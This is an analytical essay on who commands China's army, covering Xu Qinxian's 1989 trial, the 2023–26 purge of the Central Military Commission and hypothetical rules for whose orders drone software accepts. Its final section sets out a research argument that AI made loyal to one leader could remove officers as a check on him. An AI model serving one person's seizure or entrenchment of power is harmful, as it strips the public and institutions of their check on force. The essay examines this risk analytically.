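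A military court tried him in secret the following year, on 17 March 1990 according to Small Wars Journal (2025), and sentenced him to five years in prison. For decades outsiders had to rely on rumour for what he had said, until a six-hour recording of the trial appeared online in late 2025.

The court heard two versions of what Xu Qinxian had said about collective decisions. In the condensed English transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu testified that he had suggested a joint discussion by the Politburo, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, and had added that the National People's Congress could also discuss the matter because the army was now part of the state system. The indictment left out the Politburo and the commission. It alleged that he had proposed a discussion by the Congress's standing committee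 and the State Council, and had said that such an order should come from the state, not the party. Xu flatly denied making that last remark.

Xu said he accepted that the party commanded the army and had asked its organs to decide together, while the prosecution said he rejected the party's command altogether. Torigian thinks Xu's account is closer to the truth, because a general who had spent his career in the PLA was unlikely to question who commanded it. The prosecutors also had a motive to stress the legislature, since the party was anxious to show that the legislature had no independent role. But Xu had just as good a reason to play down what he had said, and the witnesses from the military region supported the indictment.

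It isn't clear that he disobeyed. He telephoned the order to his unit's political commissar but said he could not command the operation himself. The next day his fellow officers, who did not know that Yang had dismissed him the night before, persuaded him to lead the troops after all. At the trial he said that the unit had to carry out the order, but that he had been unwilling to take part. The 38th Group Army set off for Beijing without him on 20 May and got stuck only because residents blocked the roads.

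Xu based part of his defence on a party document of February 1980. Under it, members who disagreed with a decision could keep their opinion but had to carry the decision out, unless doing so would immediately cause serious consequences in an extremely urgent situation. The leadership adopted this exception after the Cultural Revolution, and Xu's case seems close to what it was meant for, but he still went to prison.

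On 24 May Yang said that some people in the military believed an order was legitimate only if Deng, Zhao and Yang had all signed it. They apparently thought the commission's authority did not rest with its chairman alone. Xu had also said that a written order would be better, but he told the court that he had a poor memory and had wanted a record in case something went wrong.

Xi later told officers of the Beijing Military Region that in 1989 the enemy had not swayed a single soldier. The claim was odd, because their own headquarters had dismissed Xu, a commander, for wavering. The army as a whole did obey Deng, however, and Xu's objection deprived it of one general and distracted it for perhaps a day.

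### Deng without a post, Jiang with one

Deng gave up the party's military chairmanship to Jiang Zemin in November 1989. By 1992, Deng held no important position, while Jiang was both general secretary and military chairman. Yet Torigian's article, reproduced by CISAC, recounts that Deng made a show of his ties to the army that year and threatened to remove Jiang. Deng had enough prestige to make that threat without holding high office.

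Jiang himself was the next leader to keep control of the army. In November 2002 he left the Central Committee and handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao, but he remained chairman of the commission. In *The PLA and the 16th Party Congress*, Mulvenon compares this with party-army relations in the years before Tiananmen. Unlike Deng, a revolutionary leader, Jiang had never served in the army, and his claim to command it rested on his office and the generals he had promoted.

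Jiang, as an ordinary party member, had to obey the Central Committee, which Hu led, but Hu, as a vice-chairman of the commission, had to obey Jiang, its chairman. Any order to the army in those two years would have come from Jiang, on the authority of the Central Committee, which had chosen him. Hu could object inside the Politburo, but only the Central Committee could replace Jiang, and it showed no sign of wanting to before he resigned in September 2004.

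No public evidence shows that Jiang and Hu ever gave the army conflicting orders, so nobody knows whom it would have obeyed. Some party members complained that there were two centres of leadership. Fewsmith reports that Jiang was said to have kept a critical role in appointments under a Politburo resolution. Hu became chairman of the Central Military Commission in 2004, but he was never able to replace Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, the vice-chairmen Jiang had promoted, with his own followers.

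| Time | Head of the party | Chairman of the commission | Who got his way |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | Vacant | Vacant | Hua and Ye |
| May and June 1989 | Zhao | Deng | Deng |
| 1992 | Jiang | Jiang | Deng, who held no high post |
| 2002–04 | Hu | Jiang | No known conflict |

Soldiers did not wait for a collective organ to vote in any of these cases. The Politburo approved the 1976 arrests afterwards, and Deng chose who attended the June 1989 meeting. The leaders still wanted such approval, probably because it made their decisions easier for the rest of the party to accept. Prestige mattered more than office in 1992, and in 1977 the army cheered for Deng while Hua was its chairman. When nobody challenged the chairman, as in 2002–04, holding the office seems to have been enough to secure the army's obedience.

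This record is an uncertain guide to Xi's position. The leaders whose prestige counted for more than formal office had all fought in the revolution, and none of them is left. Xi therefore faces no rival with Deng's standing, but he cannot draw on that kind of loyalty himself. Torigian asks whether the army would be as quick to kill for Xi as it was for Deng, and there is no recent case from which to judge.

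### One centre instead of two

Different men led the party and the commission for roughly a third of the time between 1981, when Deng became chairman, and 2012, when Xi took over. Snape argues that this arrangement is now illegitimate under the doctrine built around the chairman responsibility system. Under this doctrine, only one leader, the general secretary, can represent the party's will in the army. Jiang had said much the same when he handed the chairmanship to Hu, after keeping it for two years while Hu led the party. He called it necessary and most appropriate for one person to head the party, the state and the army.

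This is a doctrine, however, and the party charter still does not require the general secretary to be chairman. Xi could one day hand over leadership of the party and keep command of the army, as Jiang did, if the Central Committee agreed. The doctrine would then be awkward for him, because it suggests his successor should hold both posts.

Officers could probably cope with that kind of ambiguity by waiting and telephoning one another to find out what was happening, as the Shanghai radicals did in 1976. If a weapon has to accept or reject an order within seconds, someone must decide in advance whose orders it will follow.

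Engineers could use at least three rules to decide whose orders the software for the 80 drones near Taiwan accepts. The software could accept orders only from Xi Jinping himself, identified by his fingerprint and a private code. It could accept orders from whoever holds the office of chairman, according to an official register. Or it could act only if a majority of the commission's members entered their codes.

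The third version would depart from the present rules, under which the chairman decides and the other members advise him. If the engineers followed those rules exactly, an order from "the commission" would need only the chairman's approval, and the third version would behave like the second. The officers Yang described in 1989 had a stricter idea of whose approval an order needed. If a machine had required the codes of Deng, Zhao and Yang, Zhao could have stopped it by withholding his.

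### If most of the Standing Committee objects

If Xi ordered a drone attack and four of the seven members of the Standing Committee told him not to, the four could make a respectable case from the party charter. Under the charter, the Standing Committee exercises the Central Committee's powers between sessions, the army's party organisations must follow the Central Committee, and nobody may decide a major issue alone.

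Xi could cite the same document in reply, because it puts the chairman in charge of all the commission's work and requires every member to uphold him as the core. Under it, he also convenes the Standing Committee as general secretary, so he could argue that the four had not held a valid meeting. No published rule settles which of these provisions takes precedence.

The four would also have trouble reaching the army. None of them sits on the commission or is in the chain of command, and a theatre commander who took their call would risk his career. Their best lawful remedy would be for the Central Committee to choose another chairman. But the Politburo convenes the Central Committee, and Xi convenes the Politburo. His order would most likely be carried out, as Deng's was.

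Drones that obey Xi personally would attack, and so would drones that obey whoever is chairman, because Xi would still hold that office. They would act differently only if the Central Committee managed to replace him. Drones that obey the office would then accept a new chairman's order to turn back, as long as somebody had updated the register, while drones that obey Xi would go on obeying him even if he no longer held any post.

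The commission version would attack only if enough of the generals on the commission agreed. They might well side with the four, but the votes would be their own. None of the three versions would check the Standing Committee's decision. To give the Standing Committee a veto, engineers would have to build a fourth version that also checked for its approval, and no published rule requires one.

### If the chairman cannot act

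Suppose Xi has a stroke and is in a coma, with no named heir. If the presidency falls vacant, the state constitution makes the vice-president president. It has no such provision for the chairman of the military commission, and the party charter does not name an acting general secretary or chairman. The premier ranks second in the party but has no military command.

The commission's vice-chairmen may not be able to take over if the chairman is unconscious. The commission's work rules, as Snape describes them, have the vice-chairmen only "assist" the chairman, who must approve every formal meeting. Read literally, the rules would prevent the commission from formally meeting to decide what to do. But the rules are unpublished and may contain an emergency clause that outsiders haven't seen.

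The Central Committee could choose a new chairman, but the Politburo would first have to meet without the general secretary, who normally convenes it. Other leaders would surely find a way to do this. The danger is that, in the days before they agreed, rival groups might each try to secure the army first. In 1976 the plotters could rally around Hua, who was their recognised superior as first vice-chairman, but the party has no such post today.

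If a stroke incapacitated Xi, software that obeyed only him would receive no new orders. If he had approved a six-hour attack shortly beforehand, the drones would finish it even if every other leader in Beijing wanted to call it off. An aide might issue new orders by pressing Xi's finger to the fingerprint reader and typing in his code, but the aide would then be commanding the drones without the software detecting it.

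The office version would not do much better at first, because Xi would remain chairman in a coma until someone replaced him, and the register would still show his name. Once the Central Committee had chosen a successor, control could pass to him within minutes. But whoever maintained the register could enter a name before the Central Committee had voted, and the drones would obey the person named.

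Only the commission version would keep working throughout, as long as enough members remained to form a majority. They could call off the attack Xi had approved or order a new one. This is probably the safest of the three designs against accidents, but it would leave a handful of generals in charge of an armed force with no civilian above them. The doctrine that the party commands the gun was meant to prevent this.

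### If there are two chairmen

By Snape's count, the state commission gets its new members four to six months after the party commission does, so whenever the party commission changes its chairman, the old one stays head of the state commission for those months. This happened when Jiang succeeded Deng in 1989–90, Hu succeeded Jiang in 2004–05 and Xi succeeded Hu in 2012–13. The overlap caused no trouble, because none of the outgoing chairmen tried to use the state post.

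The two commissions did not always seem so interchangeable. After the 1982 constitution created the state commission, CIA analysts thought Deng might use it to get around conservatives on the party's commission who opposed his military reforms, according to a declassified 1983 assessment. *Hu Jintao and the PLA Brass* (Miller, 2007) mistakenly says the constitution gives command to the president, but Article 93 gives it to the state commission and puts that commission's chairman in charge.

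If Xi handed the chairmanship of the party's military commission to a successor at the 2027 congress, though nothing suggests that he will, he would still chair the state commission until the following March. If a crisis over Taiwan broke out in January, the successor might order the drones to attack while Xi ordered them to stay on the ground.

Since the party charter adopted the chairman responsibility system in 2017, the written rules would support both Xi and his successor, but the doctrine clearly favours the successor. Officers would probably follow the successor unless Xi's appointees still felt they owed more to Xi. In that case the successor might be in Hu's position after 2004, or even Jiang's in 1992.

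The version of the software that accepts orders only from Xi would keep the drones on the ground. The office version's response would depend on how its register described the office. If the engineers had written only "chairman of the Central Military Commission", two men would fit the description, and the drones might take off on one man's order and turn back on the other's. The commission version would have a similar problem, because new generals join the party commission in the autumn but the state commission only the following spring. Between those dates, a majority of one commission might not be a majority of the other.

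The engineers could remove the confusion by specifying the party's chairman and the party's commission, which would fit the doctrine that the party commands the gun. But from the autumn until March, the drones would not accept orders from the man whom the state constitution puts in charge of the armed forces.

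## Whether the purged Central Military Commission can still check its chairman

Seven men sat on the Central Military Commission after the party congress of October 2022. The party has since removed five of them, leaving Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who has spent the past decade mostly investigating other officers. Drone software that required approval from a majority of the members would now depend on very few people. If the commission cannot refuse its chairman anything, it cannot meaningfully control military AI, whatever codes the software checks. But the commission may never have been able to refuse him, in which case the purge changed less than it appears to have.

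### Five members in three years

The purge began in 2023, when Xi abruptly replaced the commander and deputy commander of the Rocket Force, which runs China's nuclear and conventional missiles. Soha's *Một vị tướng Trung Quốc bất ngờ thăng tiến chưa từng thấy* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of a New York Times profile, reports that investigators under Zhang Shengmin started with the Rocket Force, then moved to other services and higher ranks. Li Shangfu, the defence minister, made his last public appearance in August 2023, and the party expelled him in June 2024. In May 2026 a military court gave two former defence ministers suspended death sentences for bribery. They will probably spend the rest of their lives in prison, according to a New York Times investigation carried by Deccan Herald.

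According to The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026), the party expelled Miao Hua, the head of political work, and He Weidong, a vice-chairman, on 17 October 2025. It also expelled Lin Xiangyang, who had commanded the Eastern Theatre, that month. Zhang Shengmin became a vice-chairman.

Around 24 January 2026 the authorities placed Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, under investigation. Their formal removal took another nine months. On 28 August the legislature's standing committee dismissed them from the state commission, but nobody announced that they had left the party commission, as AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) pointed out. The Politburo expelled both men from the party on 21 September, and the Central Committee confirmed the decision in October.

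| Member of the 2022 commission | Main role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still in office |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman | Investigation in January 2026, expulsion in September |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expulsion in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from 2023 | Disappearance in August 2023, expulsion in June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Investigation in January 2026, expulsion in September |
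| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Investigation in November 2024, expulsion in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice-chairman since October 2025 |

The commission expelled two of its own members, Generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, from the armed forces, and the Politburo then approved its reports on them, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). By then Xi and Zhang Shengmin were the only working members left, so they presumably settled the cases between them. The commission could evidently still issue formal decisions with most of its members gone.

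### Counting the missing commanders

*China's disappearing generals show Xi Jinping's deepening grip on military* (The New York Times, 2026) counts at least 30 generals and admirals who ran the PLA's specialised departments and theatre commands at the start of 2023. By February 2026, nearly all of them and many of their replacements had lost their party membership or disappeared from public view. The newspaper found only seven generals who still seemed to have active roles.

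The count was based on state media reports and official announcements, so it could have included as missing an officer who was ill or had stopped appearing in public. The seven may also include newer appointees who were not among the original 30, since losing 23 out of 30 is a little short of "nearly all".

Other counts cover different groups. CSIS, cited by The Rio Times, found that more than 100 senior officers had lost their posts since 2022. The South China Morning Post counted about 30 generals under investigation since 2023 and another nine who had vanished, according to UA.News' *Likely new PLA theatre chiefs spotted at China's plenum*. The CSIS figure is probably larger because it includes more officers below the rank of full general.

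The Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, has lost its former commander, Lin, and its former political commissar, Liu Qingsong. The South China Morning Post identified likely replacements in several theatres from the insignia officers wore at an October meeting. In the Eastern Theatre, General Yang Zhibin was already known to be the commander, and Lieutenant General Zhang Jichun may be the acting commissar.

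A theatre party committee could still vote on rules for the 80 drones near Taiwan. But its leading members would be fairly new to their jobs, and they would know what had happened to their predecessors.

### The October plenum

The Central Committee held a plenum, or full meeting, from 26 to 29 October 2026. Mint reported that only 162 of its 205 full members attended. According to IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite*, which summarises an article in The Diplomat, 24 seats were vacant. The other 19 seats belonged to members who did not attend, only three of whom were under announced investigation. The absentees included the commander of the navy and the political commissar of the air force.

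Attendance was 279, including alternate members, who cannot vote. It had been 315 a year earlier and 364 in July 2024, according to Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri*, a Romanian account of a BBC report.

The meeting punished 34 people, according to the Chinese text of the communiqué. Of these, 33 lost their party membership and one, Li Yunze, lost only his party posts, so news reports that give 33 and those that give 34 are both right. The military commission had reported on 16 of the 34, and the party's civilian discipline commission on the other 18. Some of those 18 had run defence companies, so the damage to China's military establishment went beyond the 16 officers.

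The BBC counted 51 Central Committee members removed since Xi's third term began in 2022, compared with 35 in his first term and five in his second. The Diplomat counted 52, including 15 alternates. Its total includes Qin Gang, a former foreign minister who resigned his seat, and the BBC may have left him out.

The Central Committee raised Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the first such promotion between congresses since 1994, according to Neil Thomas of the Asia Society. The PLA usually has two seats there, and Zhang Youxia's fall had left it with none. But the communiqué announced no appointments to the commission's five empty seats. The Diplomat argues that Xi left them empty because he has too few full generals to choose from and can't risk promoting another who turns out to be corrupt. He had made two officers full generals in July (Associated Press, *China's military promotes 2 new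 generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks*, 2026), but neither joined the commission.

Parts of the communiqué also sound like a return to collective leadership. It calls democratic centralism the party's basic organisational principle and system of leadership. It tells leadership groups to follow their rules for discussion and decision-making strictly, and calls for tighter rules on how "number ones", the heads of party bodies, use their power. According to a commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, this much emphasis on democracy inside the party is unusual for the past decade or so.

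However, the commentary connects the new rules to corrupt bosses in localities and departments, and doesn't suggest that the rules limit Xi. Hung Yao-nan, a scholar at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told Lianhe Zaobao that the rules were aimed at officials who treat their jurisdictions as private territory.

Under the resolution that the plenum adopted, members of a leadership group should tell their number one frankly about any problem they find with him and report serious problems to the party organisation above, according to Lianhe Zaobao. This rule would be a check on the chairman if it worked at the top. But Zhang Shengmin is the only person left on the commission who could use it, and he would have to report Xi to a party organisation that Xi also leads.

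### Why Xi removed his own generals

Corruption is the best-documented explanation for the purges. Xinhua reported that Zhang Youxia and Liu took huge bribes in return for promotions, and the court also sentenced the former defence ministers for bribery. Zhang had also run the PLA's armaments department, which controlled weapons contracts and, according to Deccan Herald, had become deeply corrupt.

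Bribery doesn't explain the timing, though. Xi kept Zhang on in 2022, when Zhang was 72 and due to retire, and made him the country's top general. If bribery was as common as the purge suggests, Xi could have found grounds to remove many officers at almost any time, so something else must explain whom he removed and when. The authorities have called the sums involved exceptionally large but have not published them.

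The official charges also include disloyalty. Xinhua reported that the two men had formed cliques and been dishonest with the party, and the army's newspaper accused them of damaging Xi's authority. At a meeting of the legislature this year, Xi told the few generals still present that nobody in the military may have "a divided heart toward the party". He has worried about this since at least 2014, when he reminded officers of leaders in the Middle East and the Soviet Union who fell after their armies abandoned them. Chong Ja Ian, a researcher at Carnegie China quoted by the BBC, expects the campaign's growth to depend more on how secure Xi feels than on how much corruption there is.

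But a charge of "disloyalty" can cover corruption. In 2014 Xi described the bribe-taking of Xu Caihou, a former vice-chairman of the commission, as a betrayal of the party, so any general who sells promotions can count as disloyal. Reuters' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* quotes an official statement that describes the two men's political and economic wrongdoing as "intertwined". No one has published evidence that they plotted against Xi.

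Alternatively, Xi and Zhang Youxia may have fallen out over a promotion. By some accounts in the New York Times investigation, Xi wanted to raise Zhang Shengmin, the general leading the purge, to a position rivalling Zhang Youxia's, and Zhang Youxia objected. The dates fit this account, since Zhang Shengmin became vice-chairman in October 2025 and Zhang Youxia came under investigation three months later. A quarrel would also explain why a commander Xi had trusted for years fell so suddenly. But the order of events would be the same if Xi already suspected Zhang Youxia and promoted Zhang Shengmin for that reason.

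The evidence for a dispute over readiness is thinner. Xi wanted a breakthrough in military capabilities by 2027 and had put Zhang in charge of achieving it. The army's newspaper accused Zhang and Liu of harming combat effectiveness, and the official charges included dereliction of duty. A general who missed Xi's targets could face such charges, but so could one who told Xi the targets were unrealistic. Nothing published so far shows which happened, if either did.

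The commission may also have become ceremonial, and Xi may have thought he could manage without it. The military has kept operating since January. In November a senior Taiwanese security official reported dozens of PLA warships on unannounced exercises off the Chinese coast, according to Soha. Snape's argument that the theatre commands now do much of the planning also supports this explanation. However, it only explains how Xi could do without the generals. He had little reason to ruin them for belonging to a body that did nothing, and he may have left their seats empty because he had nobody to fill them.

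The most likely account combines these explanations. Bribery gave Xi grounds to act against almost anyone, and a quarrel with Zhang Youxia, if the reports are right, gave him a reason to choose Zhang. Xi would probably have seen both as disloyalty.

The reason for Zhang's fall will affect how willing later members of the commission are to challenge Xi. If Zhang fell only because he took bribes, an honest vice-chairman could still argue with Xi, but if he fell because he objected to a promotion, his successors will hesitate to object to anything.

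### Whether seven members could outvote one

Even before the purge, the commission had no known power to outvote its chairman. Under the chairman responsibility system, six generals who opposed an attack could have voiced their objections but not vetoed it. Nothing published shows that the commission takes binding votes, as a brigade's party committee does. The purge therefore removed no known formal check on the chairman.

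The drone software that requires codes from a majority of the commission would depart far from the rules. If the engineers had defined a majority as four of the seven seats, the drones could not take off today, because only two people have codes. If they had defined it as a majority of serving members, Xi would need Zhang Shengmin's code as well as his own. Zhang, an anti-corruption inspector, could then keep the drones on the ground, a power that no published rule gives him.

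Generals have, however, restrained a chairman informally, without voting against him. In 2011 Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, asked Hu Jintao about a stealth fighter that had flown that day, and Hu seemed to know nothing about it. John Culver, a former CIA analyst, told the New York Times that commanders treated Hu's directives as "more like suggestions they would consider". This was a poor check, because it would let officers ignore an order to stop an attack as well as an order to begin one.

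Zhang Youxia's influence was different. Xi had promoted him, but some of his standing did not depend on Xi. He had distinguished himself in the border war with Vietnam that began in 1979, his father had fought alongside Xi's father, and he knew about weapons. Hindustan Times' *Xi ally among 2 Chinese military generals expelled over 'disloyalty' and corruption* reports that he and Liu were the only members of the commission with combat experience. (It dates both men's service to the late 1970s, but Liu is 61 and would have been a boy then, so he must have fought later in the conflict.)

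If Zhang had told Xi that a landing on Taiwan would fail, or that a targeting program could not tell a warship from a ferry, Xi would have had good reason to listen. Other officers might also have found it easier to agree with Zhang than to raise the problem themselves. Whether he ever gave such warnings is unknown. In the one reported case where he opposed Xi, over the promotion, Xi went ahead and Zhang lost his career. So Zhang could give Xi advice that was hard to dismiss, but he could not stop him once he had decided.

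A leader whom nobody can overrule may still change his mind if someone he respects explains why a plan is bad. The commission now has no operational commander to give its chairman that advice.

Zhang Shengmin is less suited to that role. He joined the army in 1978, briefly commanded a platoon, and then worked for decades as a political officer before becoming an inspector. In 2012 he introduced 16 rules on what party officials in the missile force could say, according to UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo*, which summarises a Japan Times article. The Japan Times expects him to help vet candidates for the new high command, and thinks he may have to answer for any who later prove corrupt. He may therefore strongly influence which generals Xi trusts. But he has less experience to draw on if he wants to warn Xi that an attack would fail, and he rose by investigating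 the kind of officers who could give that warning.

Xi has also lost Zhong Shaojun, the trusted aide who had run the commission's General Office. The party expelled Zhong along with the generals in October.

The purge may also restrain Xi by making him less sure of his military. The New York Times suggests that losing the two top operational commanders could temporarily reduce his confidence in its readiness. Three Taiwanese officials cited by Soha believe the campaign will keep the PLA busy with its own problems. Such doubts could delay a war, but they would not give anyone the power to refuse an order, and they should fade as Xi fills the vacant posts.

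### What new appointments in 2027 could show

Analysts expect Xi to rebuild the commission at the party congress in the second half of 2027. If he fills the seats, he will have found officers he is willing to promote, but he might not trust them for long. He also chose the six generals who joined in 2022, and five of them are gone. A full commission would not necessarily be able to check him either, because growing from two members to seven would give it no more right to overrule the chairman.

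The kind of people Xi chooses would be more informative. If several new members had commanded troops and had reputations of their own, he would at least have a chance of hearing unwelcome military advice. If he appointed mostly political officers and inspectors, he would seem to care more about reliability. Zhang Shengmin will have reached 68, the customary retirement age, so keeping him would be another exception like the one Xi made for Zhang Youxia.

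A civilian vice-chairman would be a bigger change, since he would probably be the chosen heir. The appointment would also let a second civilian leader see the army's orders directly, which none has been able to do since 2012. But he would still be Xi's deputy on the commission and could not countermand an order to use the drones.

If Xi left most of the commission's seats empty, the view that it has become ceremonial would look much stronger. A shortage of full generals could plausibly explain the vacancies in 2026, but Xi can promote more before the congress.

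A list of the commission's members can't show whether a member may object and keep his seat. Outsiders might not find out for decades, as with Xu Qinxian's trial. A rule change would be easier to see. The 2027 congress could amend the party charter's provision on the chairman responsibility system, for example to let a majority of the commission call a meeting or to require a vote before the army uses force. The October communiqué contains no hint of such a change.

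## Whether AI would free the chairman from dependence on officers

Even if the commission cannot outvote its chairman, he depends on officers to carry out his orders. Hua Guofeng needed Wang Dongxing's guards in 1976, and Deng needed generals who would march on Beijing in 1989. If AI could do such work and obeyed only the chairman, officers would lose much of their remaining power to restrain him, even if no rule changed.

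### Why rulers need other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators rely on soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. These people can refuse, so a ruler has to avoid orders that too many of them would reject. The paper argues that AI that could do the same work might remove this limit if its developers made it loyal to one person. A leader could then seize or keep power with far less support than earlier rulers needed.

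Xi already commands the army, so for him the argument is mostly about keeping power and giving orders that officers might resist. The argument holds only if the AI is good enough to replace the officers and running it does not require another group of people who could refuse instead.

AI could help a chairman watch officers for signs of disloyalty. He would still need as many officers, but refusing his orders would become more dangerous for them. AI that planned operations in place of a staff might spare him from asking generals whether an attack would work. He could attack without asking soldiers to fight only if AI-controlled unmanned forces took their place.

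At a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026, Xi urged wider military use of unmanned and intelligent technologies and the gradual creation of an "intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). He also called for rigorous testing under combat conditions and better supervision of major projects. *China's Xi urges modernization of national defense, armed forces* (Gokce, 2026) quotes him repeating that the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command. The speech is consistent with either hoping to do without officers or wanting to equip them better.

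### Watching officers

The PLA has tried to buy software to monitor its own people. Probasco and colleagues found a request for an AI tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people. It would scan their posts on WeChat, Weibo and Douyin and look for gambling, gaming and the use of virtual private networks, which can get around China's internet censorship. Another request was for a system to score personnel by how many dangerous websites they had registered with and how dangerous those sites were. A unit also wanted to recover deleted information from phones and search payment records for signs of gambling.

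It is often unclear whose phones and accounts the PLA had in mind. The researchers think some of the tools may be meant to find insider threats among soldiers, but the same tools would work on civilians. The technology is fairly common. Most large Chinese cities already have surveillance cameras with facial recognition, and searching posts and payments is easier than running a battle.

These tools would probably catch a lieutenant with gambling debts more easily than a general who takes cash for promotions and discusses it only in person. No published account credits software with exposing any of the generals purged since 2023.

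Software would also leave the chairman dependent on investigators. Suppose a program screens 10,000 officers, of whom 20 are plotting against him. It flags 90 per cent of the plotters and 1 per cent of everyone else. The chairman gets about 118 names, 18 of them plotters and 100 innocent. Investigators have to work out which are which, and they could protect a friend or ruin a rival. Xi would need inspectors like Zhang Shengmin as much as before, and they would have more material to use against other officers.

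Officers who know that software reads their messages will also write fewer honest ones. The chairman might get more obedience by monitoring them but learn less about what his army can do.

### Planning without a staff

*China's AI Arsenal*, a Foreign Affairs article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), provides the main evidence that China's leaders might want software to replace officers' judgement. It examines thousands of public PLA procurement requests from the previous three years and concludes that China's political and military leaders do not trust the army's chain of command and fear it would be overmatched in a fast-moving war. The PLA may therefore be tempted to use decision-support systems as an alternative to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps".

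Some of the requests do concern high-level decisions. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA wanted software to predict social unrest and political tensions from news, social media and business data. It also wanted help allocating resources, setting military objectives and planning responses to major events.

Such requests show more clearly what the PLA wanted to buy than why. The researchers found the AI-related notices with keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset themselves. They did not count how many notices concerned each task, because many were vague or covered several tasks. The study therefore does not show how much of the buying was meant to replace officers' judgement and how much was meant to help them.

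Leaders may also distrust their officers' ability. The PLA has long complained of the "five incapables", its phrase for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, discuss this as a problem of ability. Software that helped such officers decide well would make them more useful to Xi without ending his dependence on them.

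Nouwens (2025) suggests in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that if corruption continues at the top of the PLA, its leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyal officers. She does not claim that they have started to do so.

The most ambitious version would be a "command brain", an AI system for commanding and controlling forces in battle. Nouwens reports that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next step after unmanned weapons, though a distant one. The obstacles include bias, unreliability, political risk, and a shortage of talent and trustworthy data. She wrote in October 2025, and AI has improved quickly since, so the technical problems may now be smaller. But the PLA has never fought a modern war, and better models alone would not give it combat records from one.

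The PLA hopes simulations will help with this by training inexperienced troops and producing data for the command brain. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, describes China using war games and predictive models as a substitute for combat experience. But simulated battles follow their designers' assumptions. If the designers assume that Taiwan's ports will remain usable, the command brain will learn that supplying a landing force is easy, even after thousands of simulated battles.

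Existing systems are much more limited. A laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University developed "Aiwu LLM+", which combines large language models with data analysis and a virtual assistant to plan tasks within command systems, according to Defense One (2025). The "AI commander" that Chen described is confined to a laboratory. In an article reported by Сизов in August 2026, the major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University recommended using algorithms to draft optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, but his article is not evidence of a working system.

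Wang and colleagues looked for signs that the PLA was using AI in more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. They found army, navy and air force units in the provinces using AI to manage warehouses. They found only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up battlefield decisions, with no concrete applications or published results. Secrecy may explain some of the difference, since the PLA has much more reason to hide a working command system than a warehouse management system.

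The army's newspaper also repeatedly insists on commanders' authority, which suggests almost no support there for replacing them. Lim concludes that if Xi is using AI to replace weakened commanders, he is imposing it on an institution that has publicly taken the opposite view. Officers who disliked the change could hardly refuse it openly, but they could be slow to share data or trust the results.

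A planning system would not remove the need for advice either. Suppose it gave Xi a plan to land on Taiwan and put the chance of success at 80 per cent. With no experience of command, he could not easily tell whether the plan was good or merely convincing. He could ask a second AI system to criticise it, but if both were trained on the same simulations, they might make the same mistakes, so he would probably still want to ask a general.

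### Acting without troops

PLA theorists have long imagined wars with few soldiers at the front. Iida (2022), writing for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, found that they predicted unmanned systems would take the central role in combat while people withdrew from the front lines. *China's AI Arsenal* reports that the PLA is developing attack swarms and has asked manufacturers and researchers for robot dogs and humanoid robots.

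Building a drone is easier than using it well in a war. The same article points out that an army also has to train operators quickly, plan attacks and stop its drones from destroying one another. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the PLA had coordinated many machines in practice. They note that most drones in the war in Ukraine were still controlled manually and did not work together.

Unmanned weapons also need people behind the front. PLA researchers have suggested that humanoid robots could repair equipment on the battlefield and carry 3D printers to make spare parts. But they admit that energy supply, control of the robots' movements and unreliable algorithms are still problems. Until engineers solve them, people will have to charge the 80 drones near Taiwan, load their explosives and repair them.

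Those people may have less chance to refuse than a pilot would. A pilot ordered to attack a ferry might see the passengers and turn back, but a mechanic who loads a drone in the afternoon may not know that it will attack a ferry that night. The chairman would still need the mechanic to do the work, but no longer to agree with the attack. Unmanned weapons could therefore weaken officers and soldiers as a check on the chairman well before replacing most of them.

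AI would reduce the chairman's dependence on officers more for some tasks than for others. A strike at sea is relatively easy to hand to machines, because it may last only minutes and nobody has to hold ground afterwards. Putting down a mass protest in Beijing would be much harder. In 1989 Xu Qinxian's superiors wanted 15,000 soldiers from his army alone. To suppress such a protest without soldiers, Xi would need machines that could clear streets, guard buildings, and tell a protester from a shopkeeper, probably for weeks. Occupying Taiwan would take even more machines.

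### When officers send false reports

Lim's main objection to replacing officers with software is that the software would depend on what officers report. Purges make it dangerous to report bad news. If officers respond by exaggerating their units' readiness, a decision-support system that uses their reports will exaggerate it too. The chairman would then receive the same false picture from a source that seems impartial.

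Suppose ten brigades have 100 armoured vehicles each, but only 60 in each brigade work, or 600 in total. Battalion commanders have seen colleagues disappear, so they add 10 per cent to the number they report. Brigade commanders and then the theatre command's staff each add another 10 per cent.

600 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 799

If a landing requires 750 working vehicles, the software will calculate a surplus of 49 and recommend going ahead. The force is actually 150 vehicles short, even though nobody exaggerated by more than a tenth.

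Comparing the brigades would not necessarily expose false reports. If nine brigades falsely reported about 80 working vehicles and a tenth honestly reported 60, the software might flag the honest brigade. Its commander could then face an investigation for telling the truth, and other commanders would learn to inflate their reports.

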